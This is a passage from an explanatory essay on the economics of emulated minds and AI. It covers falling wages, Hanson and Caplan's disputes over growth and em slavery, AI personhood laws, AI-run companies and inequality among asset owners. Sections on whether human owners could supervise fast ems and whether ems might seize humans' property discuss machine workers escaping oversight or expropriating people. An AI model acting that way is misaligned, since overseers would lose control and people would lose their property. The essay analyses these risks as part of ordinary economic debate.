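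Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes this argument in detail. Wages would stay the same if everything in the economy doubled together, but if land can't double, each additional worker adds less to output, which pushes wages down. Better technology can outweigh this for a long time, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, but the essay argues that physical limits must eventually slow technological progress. The lowest possible wage would then be the energy cost of running a machine worker, which might be less than the cost of feeding a person. The author guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within a century.

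Some economists reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning some task at which they give up the least by specialising. Epoch AI accepts this but points out that it only guarantees humans something to trade, and the pay could still be too low to buy food.

Hanson expects the fraction of income paid as wages to rise in an em economy, whereas Restrepo expects labour's share of income to go to zero. They differ mostly because Hanson counts what ems earn as wages, while Restrepo counts what machines earn as income from computing power. A high wage share in an em economy would do little to help a human with only labour to sell, or an em whose whole wage went on rent.

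### Whether almost everyone could gain

Hanson argued in 1994 that a transition to uploads could make almost everybody better off. People's ability to earn wages would lose much of its value, but the total value of all assets would rise, including real estate, company shares and the earning power of the uploads themselves. Someone who owned a little of each kind of asset would gain more from them than they lost in wages, and could stop working and still get richer every year.

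In the worked example, a worker whose wage falls from 100 to 1 breaks even if she owns 1% of the other assets, because her income from them rises from 1 to 100 and her total stays at 101. If a clan limited copies to 2,500 and she had no stake in the clan, she would need to own 2% to break even.

Hanson's argument holds only if people own shares in the firms that lend to uploads, and a large part of the uploads' wages goes towards repaying those loans. That requires competition between uploads and laws that let lenders protect themselves, for example by refusing to lend to any family of copies in which one member has deliberately defaulted. People also need a way to diversify, so Hanson proposed letting them trade a fraction of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. He also worried about tax laws that encourage families to put most of their wealth into a house.

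Selling a share of future wages works only while buyers still expect human wages to hold up. Once investors expect wages to crash, a share of a young lawyer's future earnings will be worth very little.

Even with good timing, people who can't work or whose skills are already poorly paid have little to trade, and many of them own almost nothing, so rising asset prices don't help them. In the io9 interview, Hanson said that humans without assets might or might not get charity from other humans, and that emulations might mainly offer them a chance to become ems.

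Caplan, writing on Econlib, is more optimistic about humans as a group. He says nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalised if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, and that humans in Hanson's scenario would likewise be "fabulously wealthy". According to Hanson's *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan later argued that humans would keep all the wealth because ems would own nothing. Hanson expects the human share to fall slowly while total human wealth rises.

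Both refer to an average. In the worked example, the other owners have 10,000 in total, whether there are a million of them or one. Hanson's claim is right in the sense that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. He recommended taxing uploads and copies to pay for this if voters demanded action, but warned that political systems have often failed to make such deals.

### The dispute over monthly doubling

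Hanson's book assumes that an em economy would double every month, much faster than the 18-month doubling time in his formal model. At that rate, the economy would grow 4,096-fold in a year. According to the book's *Introduction*, this growth would come less from innovation than from an increase in the number of ems.

In his Econlib review, Caplan calls this the "single craziest claim" in the book and quotes the two arguments for it. The first is that some 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. The second is that farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones. Another jump of similar size would cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month.

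Caplan replies that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth. Zoning rules alone could be enough to do so, and even the most welcoming country would have plenty of other regulations. Natural resources and good locations would also be scarce. If ems were bad at any crucial task, everyone would have to wait for humans to do it. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that people could have said the same before farming or industry. Such obstacles may have delayed those eras, but people eventually overcame them. He expects people to overcome them with ems too, especially since the first city or nation to do so might quickly dominate the world. Overcoming Bias adds that growth rates have twice jumped more than fiftyfold.

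In a second post on Econlib, Caplan still disagrees, arguing that monthly doubling would require overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks because bigger and faster changes meet more of them. Even if ems arrive, he puts the chance of monthly doubling at one in a million or less. He also thinks Hanson is applying standard growth theory to a situation it was never designed to handle.

Caplan has the stronger argument on the one-month claim. A printer that can copy its own parts still needs somebody to mine the metal, build the power station and make the chips, and two past jumps are very little evidence for the size of a third. But he is far too confident in putting the odds at one in a million. The same reasoning would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution, and he offers no model in which factories can make workers and growth barely changes. An outcome between Caplan's view and Hanson's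 45% a year seems more likely than either.

Economists now have much the same argument about AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti expect the tasks that are hardest to improve to hold back growth, while Davidson and colleagues find that growth could explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that the last bottleneck will be human checking of AI output.

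The fall in wages doesn't depend on how fast the economy grows. The worked example doesn't include a growth rate, and the wage would still reach 1 if building the 10,000 machines took fifty years. Slow growth would give people more time to save and governments more time to respond.

Caplan's bottlenecks would also change who gets the money. If zoning allowed only 2,500 machines, the surplus of 2,500 would go to whoever owned the permitted sites or the machines on them. If the bottleneck was a task that only humans could do, people who could do it would be paid well, and wages might keep rising as they do in the first phase of Hanson's model. Caplan's objection could protect human wages mainly in this second case, which requires ems to be worse than humans at something essential. An accurate emulation of a skilled person, with a good enough body, shouldn't be worse at any essential task.

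Hanson's claim that almost everyone could gain is more fragile. If the wage still fell to 1 but bottlenecks limited the rise in the other owners' income to tenfold, the worker in the example would need to own 11% of the other assets to break even, instead of 1%. Epoch AI also relies on rapid technical progress as the main force that could keep wages up for a while. If progress is slow and land or energy is scarce, wages could fall sooner, and investments could grow too slowly to replace the lost wages.

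## Whether copied workers would be owned, indebted or free

Copying pushes wages towards the cost of upkeep whether or not the copies are free. Their legal status still affects who gets any surplus and what an employer may do to a worker who disappoints. In a 2016 debate on their blogs, Hanson expected most emulations to be free people, many of them in debt, while Caplan expected most to be slaves.

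### Four ways to divide the rights over a worker

*The Future of Slavery*, Hanson's Overcoming Bias review of the economics of slavery, divides ownership of a person into the rights to control that person's pain, actions and income. A slave is someone for whom another party holds all three rights. Hanson describes four ways of handling them.

- **Full control.** The owner directs the work, threatens pain to get it done and keeps the income. Galley rowers, silver miners and cotton pickers worked this way.
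- **Mixed control.** The worker decides many details of the job, rarely suffers pain and keeps part of the income. Owners used this for household slaves and complex jobs, and some slaves saved enough to buy their freedom. Employees sell similar rights for short periods, but they can change jobs more easily.
- **Debt.** The worker chooses a job and a home but owes payments on a loan, or a percentage of earnings. The lender gets the payments and the worker keeps the rest.
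- **Ransom.** The owner sells the rights back to the worker or the worker's associates. The worker then keeps the income, but often has to repay whoever financed the purchase.

The emulated lawyer in the earlier example earns $100,000 a year and costs $10,000 to run. Under some invented terms, the $90,000 surplus would divide as follows.

| Arrangement | Owner or lender gets each year | Worker gets each year |
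|---|---|---|
| Full control | $90,000 | Nothing |
| Mixed control, with a $10,000 bonus | $80,000 | $10,000 |
| Debt of $300,000 at 10% interest | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Ransom of $900,000, borrowed at 10% | $90,000 | Nothing |

The lawyer in the last row is legally free but has no more money than the slave in the first row. Her owner won't sell for less than she is worth as a slave, and at 10% interest, $90,000 a year is worth $900,000. She gains only if freedom makes her more productive. If she earned $110,000 as a free lawyer, she could pay the interest and keep $10,000, and her former owner would lose nothing.

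An owner who cares only about money should let a slave buy her freedom if she would work better free and somebody will lend her the price. Hanson thinks American plantation owners rarely did this because threats of pain made field workers more productive.

### Caplan's argument that most would be slaves

Caplan argues in five steps that a large majority of ems would in effect be slaves, with "little human personality":

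1. Most people won't see ems as human, because human empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with one another. Legal systems won't treat ems as human either.
2. Humans will initially choose which brains to copy and what situations the copies wake up in. Without moral or legal barriers, they will choose out of self-interest, and slavery will be an option.
3. Apart from those barriers, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that employers don't know how much each worker can do. This is especially true if employers can select docile people.
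4. Copying gives employers that knowledge. They can start a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives to excel and record what they achieve. They can then threaten every later copy with horrible pain if it does worse.
5. Human control is unlikely to lapse later. Treating ems well would cost more as the em economy grew, and docile ems wouldn't organise a rebellion.

Caplan isn't troubled by this prospect, because he doesn't think ems would be conscious.

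Hanson argues in his book that pain probably doesn't motivate workers in advanced industries well, since employers there hardly ever use it today. On Econlib, Caplan replies that free workers would quit if an employer tried it. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and the fear of execution motivated them powerfully. But Caplan also concedes, in a remark quoted on Overcoming Bias, that Soviet and Nazi slaves were normally unproductive, which makes the nuclear scientists look like an exception.

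### Hanson's reply

Hanson first argues that the people scanned would be volunteers, since the first scans would be fatal. He expects them to be high earners at the peak of their careers who live under laws against slavery, and who would refuse to be scanned if they expected their copies to be slaves.

This protects the first ems better than later ones. Overcoming Bias predicts that developers will soon move on to scanning the most promising young children, who are in no position to bargain. Hanson also concedes that attitudes to slavery could change, and that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill a whole sector.

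That concession makes the history of slavery less reassuring. Hanson says slaves were usually a minority, about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. The southern figure is too low, since the 1860 census counted about a third of the people in the slave states as slaves. Slave populations usually shrank unless wars replenished them, because interest rates were too high for owners to profit from raising children. An em's owner, by contrast, could replace it immediately from a saved state.

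Hanson therefore puts more weight on demand, meaning which arrangement gets the best work out of people. He expects automation to take over simple jobs and the remaining jobs to become more complex, easier to sabotage and more dependent on motivation. Docility wouldn't help much either, because personality researchers associate it with both agreeableness, which can raise productivity, and neuroticism, which lowers it.

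Finally, he argues that debt "should be good enough". An investor who pays for a copy can recover the money through loan payments, without the loss of motivation that slavery causes. An em who falls on hard times can also run more slowly to save money instead of selling itself.

The disagreement about productivity depends on whether Caplan's fourth step is right. Testing a few dozen copies would show how quickly a lawyer can draft a standard lease, but not whether she could have found a better argument in an unprecedented case. Peter McCluskey similarly objects, in a comment on Caplan's post, that employers would have such good information only if tasks were fairly uniform and stayed that way. An owner could give the same case to two copies and compare the results, but this would double the cost, and two copies of the same person might slack off in the same way.

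Hanson has the better argument about how owners would treat skilled workers, but that doesn't mean those workers would be free. An owner who gave the lawyer interesting cases and a bonus could still sell or delete her. If slavery is no more profitable than debt, someone who already owns an em has little reason to free it, and none without payment. Whether ems start out as property depends mostly on the first step of Caplan's argument, which is about law and sympathy.

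### When owning a worker is worth nothing

An older theory of slavery suggests that owning workers could lose its value anyway. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, tried to explain why Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. Russia had plenty of land, so landowners had to pay peasants as much as they could earn by farming for themselves, which left the landowners almost nothing. The state wanted a large class of landowners to serve in its wars, so it stopped peasants from moving, which let landowners take most of what the peasants produced.

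Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, though any two of them can.

He also worked out when an owner would free a slave. Let P_f and P_s be what a free worker and a slave produce, W_f the free worker's wage and W_s the cost of keeping a slave. The owner frees the slave only if

P_f − P_s > W_f − W_s.

The left side is the output lost by using a slave instead of a free worker, and the right side is the saving in wages. As population grows and technology stands still, free workers' wages fall to subsistence and the saving disappears. Owning people then becomes "pointless", and they go free "provided they stay poor". Land is now scarce, so landowners can live on rent.

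A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias argues that if an em earned only 0.1% more than its upkeep, monitoring that cost 0.1% of its upkeep would use up the entire surplus. Even a slight preference among customers for free workers would have the same effect.

We can test this with the worked example from the discussion of wages, in which each copy costs 1 to maintain. We assume a free copy produces just enough to cover its wage.

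| Situation | Free wage | Cost of keeping a slave | Slavery pays if a slave produces more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free copying, hardware at cost | 1 | 1 | 100% of a free worker's output |
| Free copying, but only 2,500 machines | 2 | 2, including rent | 100% |
| One owner limits copies to 2,500 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Free ems refuse to work for less than 4 | 4 | 1 | 25% |

Domar's argument applies to the first two rows. In those cases, slavery saves employers nothing, and when machines are scarce, the machines' owners collect the surplus, as landowners did.

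When one owner limits the number of copies, owning them is worth 2,500 a year, and the owner would keep them as slaves even if slavery cut their output by almost half. In a 2006 email debate with the bioethicist Hughes, Hanson said that upload wages could stay far above cost only if someone prevented the vast majority of uploads from existing. In the example, the owner prevents 7,500 of a possible 10,000 copies from existing.

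Even this owner doesn't need to control the lawyers' daily lives. She could free them, let them choose their own clients, charge each a licence fee of 1 a year and still collect 2,500. But she would have to stop them from copying themselves by permanently denying them access to their own files. Her profit depends on the exclusive right to make copies, so a society could abolish every other feature of slavery without reducing it.

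The last row is a more serious problem for Domar's argument. If free ems insist on a wage of 4, a slave owner saves 3 on every copy and has good reason to make more. As slaves multiplied, the wage would fall to 1 and the free ems would lose their jobs. Slavery would no longer save owners money by then, but most workers would already be slaves. Domar's argument therefore gives some hope for a mature em economy but very little for the early years, when wages are still high.

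The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. Domar admitted that it couldn't explain why serfdom didn't return to England after the Black Death, when there was suddenly much more land per worker. He suggested that landowners were too divided to get the government to act. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) gives stronger support, finding that serfdom in more than 11,000 Bohemian villages in 1757 was harsher where there was more land per worker, after controlling for other influences. Scarce labour seems to give owners a motive for coercion, but they also need a government that will help them.

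### Whether human owners could stay in command

Caplan's slave owners would need to monitor workers who think much faster than they do. McCluskey estimates that if a human checked once a day, an ordinary em worker would go three or four years of its own time between checks. The longest sea voyages of past centuries lasted about that long, and slavery didn't usually work under such conditions. Top em managers might do thousands of years of work between checks. McCluskey expects a company under close human control to be too static to compete with one that gave its em managers more discretion.

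But an owner can pause an em to review its work, though the pauses reduce its average speed. An em running at a thousand times human speed lives through a day in about 86 seconds. If its owner stops it after each of these days and spends ten minutes reviewing its work, the em runs for 86 seconds out of every 686, and its average speed falls to about 126 times human speed.

Humans could supervise fast ems closely, but a rival who skipped human review would work eight times as fast. Owners could hire other fast ems as supervisors, but those supervisors would need supervision too.

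A reader of Caplan's Econlib review suggested that a small group of humans would control the ems from the start. Hanson replied that control isn't always easy, and told him to consider how much control stockholders have over public companies. Caplan had used the same comparison in the review to reassure people, writing that robots would dominate humans no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders.

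Both can be right, because shareholders get paid without running anything. This works because courts would act against managers who kept the money. Human owners who no longer understood their companies would depend on courts in the same way, and ems might do most of the work of running those courts.

### Whether ems would take what humans own

Hanson hopes that humans would become the retirees of the em world. In a passage from his book that Econlib reprints, he asks why workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings. One reason is that doing so would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on, and another is that workers have social ties to retirees. Ems might leave humans and their savings alone for the same reasons, if they used the same or closely linked institutions and kept many ties to humans. His 1994 warning that segregation invites revolt rests on the same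 idea.

He acknowledges that the comparison isn't exact, because workers expect to retire one day and ems don't expect to become human. But retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways, so working ems would have some reason to protect the property of people who no longer work.

Caplan replies that this protection would have to last for a very long time. Ems would live through millennia in one human year, so even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%. His figure implies about 100 generations a year. The chance that all of them leave humans alone is 0.995^100, or about 61%, so the chance that at least one doesn't is

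1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%.

At a thousand times human speed, one human year contains 100 em generations of 10 years each, or 40 generations of 25 years each. The table shows how the result changes with the number of generations and the risk per generation.

| Risk per generation | 40 generations | 100 generations | 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 2% | 5% | 39% |
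| 0.005% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 5% |

The answer depends almost entirely on the 0.5% figure, for which Caplan offers no evidence. Keeping the total risk at 5% over ten human years, at 100 generations a year, would require a risk per generation of one hundredth of his figure. Few human institutions have records long enough to justify confidence in a risk that low.

The formula also assumes that every generation faces the same known risk, independently of the others. Suppose instead that shared institutions have a 50% chance of being stable, with almost no risk, and a 50% chance of being fragile, with a 1% risk per generation. The average risk for the first generation is still 0.5%, and the risk over 100 generations is 32%, which is close to Caplan's number. But over 1,000 generations it is only 50%, because stable institutions would probably survive.

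The risk could also change over time. The first ems would remember human childhoods and have human friends, but later ones might not. But Hanson expects the human share of wealth to shrink, which would leave less to steal. Some parts of a takeover, such as building and moving machines, would also proceed at physical speed, so ems that thought a thousand times faster wouldn't have a thousand times as many opportunities.

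Caplan's calculation exaggerates the long-run risk if institutions might be stable, but Hanson's reason for expecting stability is also weak. Ems could take property from humans without making their own property less secure, because everyone would know who was human. In the 1530s, Henry VIII confiscated the land of the English monasteries, and English property law survived. Humans would be safer if they kept their savings in the same funds as retired ems, because nobody could then seize one group's savings without damaging the other's.

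Caplan expects owners to copy docile people, so he doesn't predict a revolt. His 40% estimate applies only if Hanson is right about everything else. But Caplan's scenario has no shared institutions to fall back on if selection for docility fails, and humans would then face a huge population of slaves with strong reasons to rebel.

### Legal personhood in 2025 and 2026

Some recent American bills on the legal status of AI might also cover ems. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, from the 2025–2026 session, defines AI as software, machines or systems that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", which also fairly describes ems. The bill would declare such systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would do the same, and would also bar AI systems from being recognised as spouses.

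Legislators have introduced bills like these in 12 states since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and that a court challenge to Utah's law was pending in June. It finds that none of the laws and bills it covers has an expiry date, and suggests making legislators renew such laws every ten years.

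AI Frontiers expects bans on AI personhood to have little immediate effect, because AI systems have no legal rights to lose. The bans mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood later.

The effect on ems could be much larger. If a court applied Tennessee's law to ems, a volunteer scanned there would be a legal person until the scan killed her, but her copy couldn't own anything. The copy also couldn't sue to enforce the contract the volunteer had signed, though a trust run by humans might be able to. The US Constitution's ban on slavery overrides state law, but a court would first have to decide whether the ban protects a copy.

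This weakens Hanson's first reply to Caplan. His volunteers rely on laws against slavery, and four states now have statutes that might leave their copies outside those laws. Some of the statutes' sponsors had religious reasons, and Oklahoma's wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI. They weren't thinking about ems, so legislators might feel differently about a copy of someone they knew.

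### Companies run by AI

An AI system that can't be a legal person might still run a company, which can be one. In *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law*, an article for The Conversation, Gervais and Nay (2023) pointed out that several states don't require humans to oversee a limited liability company, and argued that a company formed in one of them could operate in every other state.

Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, may become such a state. In mid-2026, it announced a draft law for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", which an AI agent could manage without directors or employees. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) explains that the company could own property, make contracts and go to court. It would have a *member*, roughly an owner, who could be a human or another company. The member would have to provide capital but would have limited liability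 beyond that, except in cases such as fraud. A committee of state officials would oversee a 30-month trial of these companies. The legislature could take up the bill in January 2027.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a more general version called the "A-corp". It is meant to address the problem that courts can't deter an AI agent if they can't tell which of many copies did the harm. An A-corp is a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. Its AI manager holds a secret digital key and can give other AIs limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. Banks and customers check these permissions against a public registry. Anything an AI does with the company's credentials counts as the company's act, so the company pays for any harm, whichever copy caused it.

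The proposal also gives the AIs a reason to supervise one another. They need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals. A copy with different goals could waste both, so A-corps that delegated carelessly would tend to run out of money.

Arbel and colleagues designed this structure for AI, but it would also suit a clan. A client harmed by one of 10,000 identical lawyers could sue the clan's company without working out which lawyer was at fault.

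An A-corp's income would go to its human owners, who could take all the assets as dividends and close the company. But Arbel and colleagues suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might pay its AIs a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals, which is mixed control in Hanson's terms.

They also consider the objection that A-corps would make wealth more unequal. They reply that the gains from automation might otherwise go to the few companies that own the technology, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the same few companies could also own most of the A-corps.

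When workers are cheap to copy, an owner can also use limited liability to avoid paying for much of the damage they cause, by putting each copy in a separate company. Suppose a firm with $10 million in capital runs 100 copies of an engineer, and one causes $5 million of damage. The victims get everything they are owed. If the owner had instead put each copy in its own company with $100,000, the victims would get $100,000 and the owner would keep the other 99 companies.

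Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises Claudio Zucca's paper on this problem for AI. Owners can create entities at almost no cost, so a capital requirement for each one becomes ineffective. Many entities also run on the same model, so one defect can cause harm through all of them. Zucca would add up liability across all entities under common control and make developers pay for harm caused by defects in their models. A clan has the same weakness, since its members would share any flaw in the original.

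Delaware's draft has drawn similar criticism. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, told the state's governor that it could shield powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless actions (TechRadar, *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*). Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said the aim is to define who is liable (WHYY, *‘Not putting brakes on’*). The draft makes members liable if they fail to keep a company adequately capitalised. On Zucca's analysis, that won't be enough unless regulators look at everything the member owns.

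Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose companies run only by machines and think that almost any rights for AI would lead towards human disempowerment. They want the law to require that a natural person (a human being) control every AI system. They also argue that the architecture of current neural networks makes them unlikely to be conscious. That argument is harder to make about an emulation, which reproduces the organisation of a human brain. A court applying their rule would have to decide whether a copy of a natural person is a machine that needs a human controller or a person who could be a controller.

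## How inequality among owners grows over time

Once copying has pushed wages down to upkeep, most income goes to people who own hardware, land and other assets. Some of them own far more than others. That gap could stay as it is, or it could widen until the largest owners held almost everything.

### Why capital accumulation used to limit itself

Rich people tend to save more of their income than poor people, and they often earn higher returns on their savings. In his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality therefore tends to grow from one generation to the next unless something like a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about a future in which AI and robots can do all human work.

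In an economy that needs human workers, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. Suppose owners have 100 machines, each earning $10 a year, and then double the number. If every machine needs someone to run it, there won't be enough workers, and the return might fall to $4 per machine. The owners' total income would then drop from $1,000 to $800, while wages would rise as firms competed for workers. If the new machines can do much of the work by themselves, the return might fall only to $9, and the owners' income would rise to $1,800.

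| Situation | Return per machine | Owners' income | Wages | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 machines | $10 | $1,000 | $2,000 | 33% |
| 200 machines that need workers | $4 | $800 | $2,850 | 22% |
| 200 machines that mostly don't | $9 | $1,800 | $2,150 | 46% |

Economists call capital and labour *gross complements* if accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income, and *gross substitutes* if it raises that share. When they are complements, an individual owner still gains by adding a machine, because other owners bear most of the fall in returns. But if all the rich do this, they become poorer relative to workers.

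The evidence that capital and labour have been complements is strong. Capital's share of income in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, even though capital per worker has grown enormously. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital doesn't easily replace labour in the United States. Among countries with the most advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarcer input.

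Piketty's main evidence to the contrary is that capital's share of income dipped in Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, even though both countries had less capital relative to output. Trammell and Patel point out that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite an analysis that excludes housing, accounts for depreciation and price changes, and finds the opposite pattern.

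Piketty now puts more weight on politics. *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later* (Piketty, 2025) describes a long movement towards equality since the late eighteenth century and credits revolts and the institutions they produced, such as universal suffrage, free education and progressive taxes. If he is right, that movement could continue after machines replace labour, as long as the institutions survive. The studies of substitution show that returns fall as capital accumulates, but not that falling returns did more than politics to limit inequality.

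### What changes when savers can buy workers

A saver who buys a computer and runs an emulated lawyer on it adds both a machine and a worker. Returns on capital therefore need not fall because there are too few people to use the machines. Trammell and Patel expect capital's share of income to rise towards 100% once AI can do all work. Their reasoning relies on cheap copying, so it should apply to emulations too. If emulations are property, whatever they earn beyond their upkeep is capital income. If they are free but earn only their upkeep, their wages go to the owners of hardware and energy.

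Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that it would reach 100%. People stop adding capital when its return no longer covers its yearly loss in value plus the reward they need for waiting. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because better models come out. If savers also want 3%, each new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. Albrecht thinks people could easily stop adding capital when its share is 50–70%, with workers still earning the rest.

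This objection is weaker for emulations than for ordinary machines. Albrecht holds the number of workers fixed, but copying adds more. He allows that labour's share would go to zero if capital could replace workers perfectly, and an accurate emulation comes close to being a perfect replacement. The main exception is work that customers want a human to do. Trammell concedes in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a follow-up to his essay with Patel, that such work complicates their argument, since part of putting on a concert is employing human performers.

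Obsolescence also slows accumulation less than Albrecht suggests. A computer that loses 30% of its value because a better one has come out can still do the same work. Its owner has lost money, but the next dollar they save buys more computing. That is why a faster fall in computer prices raises growth in Hanson's model.

Albrecht's point about land is harder to answer. If machines need land and land runs out, the returns on machines will eventually fall. But the income would then go to landowners, and workers who compete with cheap copies would be no better off. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of income now comes from natural resources, and they expect that share to stay low until solar panels and robot factories begin to fill the world.

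A capital share close to 100% is plausible in an economy of copied workers, but reaching it might take decades. Albrecht's middle scenario could describe most of that period.

### From unequal wages to unequal assets

If nearly all income comes from assets, the distribution of income starts to resemble that of assets, which is much less equal. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one holder has everything. Trammell and Patel give an American Gini of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

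For publicly traded shares, the coefficient is above 0.9. They calculate this from the following distribution in 2023:

| Group of households, by wealth | Share of public stock |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

The Gini coefficient is 0.90, assuming an even split of shares within each group. The true figure is probably higher, because ownership is very unequal even within the richest 1%.

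The figure for shares is a better guide to an automated economy than the figure for wealth. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, usually their own homes, which don't help build or run robots. If everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as the capital share approached 100%. Since the rich own most of the assets that automation would make more productive, the Gini could rise well above 0.75.

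Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, split this change into parts. Let π_K, π_H and π_S be the shares of income that go to physical capital, human work and AI software. V_K is the variance across people in the logarithm of their physical capital, measured relative to the average, and V_H and V_S are the same for the other two. C_KH and the other C terms are covariances, which are high when the same people own a lot of both. Overall inequality is then

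V = π_K² V_K + π_H² V_H + π_S² V_S + 2π_K π_H C_KH + 2π_K π_S C_KS + 2π_H π_S C_HS.

Growiec and colleagues expect V_H to be the smallest variance, because everyone has exactly one brain. They expect V_S to be the largest, because a handful of companies own the leading AI models. As income shifts from human work to assets, it shifts from the most equally distributed input to ones that are distributed less equally.

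The table applies the formula to invented numbers. The variances are 0.5 for human work, 2 for physical capital and 4 for software. The correlation is 0.8 between physical capital and software, and 0.3 for each of the other pairs.

| Stage | Physical capital | Human work | Software | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 35% | 60% | 5% | 0.67 |
| AI stays a tool, or automates only some essential tasks (long run) | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.64 |
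| Full automation (early) | 30% | 10% | 60% | 2.51 |
| Full automation (long run) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |

If AI remains a tool, it becomes abundant while the people who use it stay scarce, so AI's share of income shrinks again. The long-run result is the same if only some of the essential tasks are automated, because people move into the remaining tasks, which limit the output of the whole economy and therefore pay well. In this case, inequality may rise for longer before it falls.

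Full automation removes the human bottleneck and makes hardware the scarce input, because an owner can copy software onto every available machine almost at once but has to build each machine. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect the owners of computers and robots to end up with nearly all the income. Before then, software owners might do extremely well, and inequality could rise above its final level. In the example, inequality overshoots only because the same people own both software and hardware. If owning one were unrelated to owning the other, inequality in the early stage would be about 1.7, below the final level.

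Growiec and colleagues derived this for AI, but an emulation's saved state is also software that runs on scarce machines. The result matches the earlier example of free copying with only 2,500 machines, in which the hardware owners collected the surplus. The result does not hold if one party owns the best saved state and limits copying, because that party can then keep part of the income indefinitely.

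Using logarithms also creates a technical problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and many people own no capital. Growiec and colleagues avoid this with a second formula for disposable income, which gives a similar result.

The formula treats inequality within each kind of asset as constant. It therefore describes a single large rise in inequality, as everyone's income comes to depend on what they own, and leaves out any further divergence between owners.

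### How owners drift apart

Trammell and Patel say that for inequality to level off after full automation, everyone would have to face the same tax rate, suffer no shocks to their wealth, save the same fraction of their income and earn the same return. All fortunes would then grow at the same speed. They suggest that the income Gini might settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

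Even if the first two conditions held, the last two probably wouldn't. Someone who lives entirely off investments, earns a return r and saves a fraction s of the income has a fortune that grows at s × r a year. Suppose two people each start with $1 million and earn 20%. One saves 90% of her income and the other saves 60%, so their fortunes grow at 18% and 12%. With continuous compounding, the ratio between them after 40 years is

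e^((0.18 − 0.12) × 40) = e^2.4 ≈ 11.

The first has about $1.3 billion and the second about $120 million. With yearly compounding, the first has about 8 times as much as the second. The thriftier person spends less than the other for the first 23 years, but after that she spends more than the other each year and still gets richer faster.

| Habits and returns | Gap in growth rates | Wealth ratio after 40 years |
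|---|---|---|
| Save 90% and 60%, both earning 20% | 6 points | 11 |
| Save 90% and 60%, both earning 5% | 1.5 points | 1.8 |
| Both save 75%, earning 24% and 20% | 3 points | 3.3 |
| Save 90% at 24%, and 60% at 20% | 9.6 points | 47 |

At a 5% return, the same difference in habits barely matters over a working life. This is why gross substitution matters so much to the argument. While labour is scarce, accumulation lowers returns, which slows the divergence, and it raises the wages of people who own nothing. If returns stay at 20%, neither happens.

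Large investors can often earn higher returns because they can afford better advice and have access to more investments. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. Trammell and Patel add that private firms held 19% of American corporate capital by 2025, up from 8% in 2000, and most people can't buy shares in them. The usual explanation for this shift is that much of a modern firm's value lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess. The saved state of an excellent lawyer would be especially hard for outsiders to assess, because publishing the details could help someone steal it.

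AI might reduce this advantage by making it cheaper to value such firms or to pool small savings. But small investors are unlikely ever to earn higher returns than large ones, and even a small gap in returns compounds if it persists.

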